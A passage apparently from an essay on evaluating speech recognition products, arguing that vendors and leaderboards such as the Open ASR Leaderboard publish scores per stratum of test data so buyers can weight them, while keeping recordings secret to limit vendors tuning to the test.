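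Publishing a separate score for each stratum of the test data is cheaper than running a common test, and it would help even if vendors kept choosing their own data. If a vendor had to report "easy 98, hard 60", buyers could weight the scores to match their own mix of easy and hard cases. A blank next to "hard" would also be more noticeable than a missing sentence about the test data. Someone other than the vendors would have to define the strata, since vendors could choose definitions that favor them.

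This remedy conflicts with secrecy. The Open ASR Leaderboard reports only averages over its private recordings so that developers can't aim at a single set. Truong and colleagues cite economic research with a similar finding, that people who don't know how an evaluator will weight their tasks spread their effort more evenly. But a buyer needs the detail that those designs withhold. An operator could provide some of it by publishing scores for broad strata, such as phone calls or accented speech, while keeping the recordings secret and replacing them regularly. Developers would then know that phone calls count, but they could raise that score only by getting better at phone calls.
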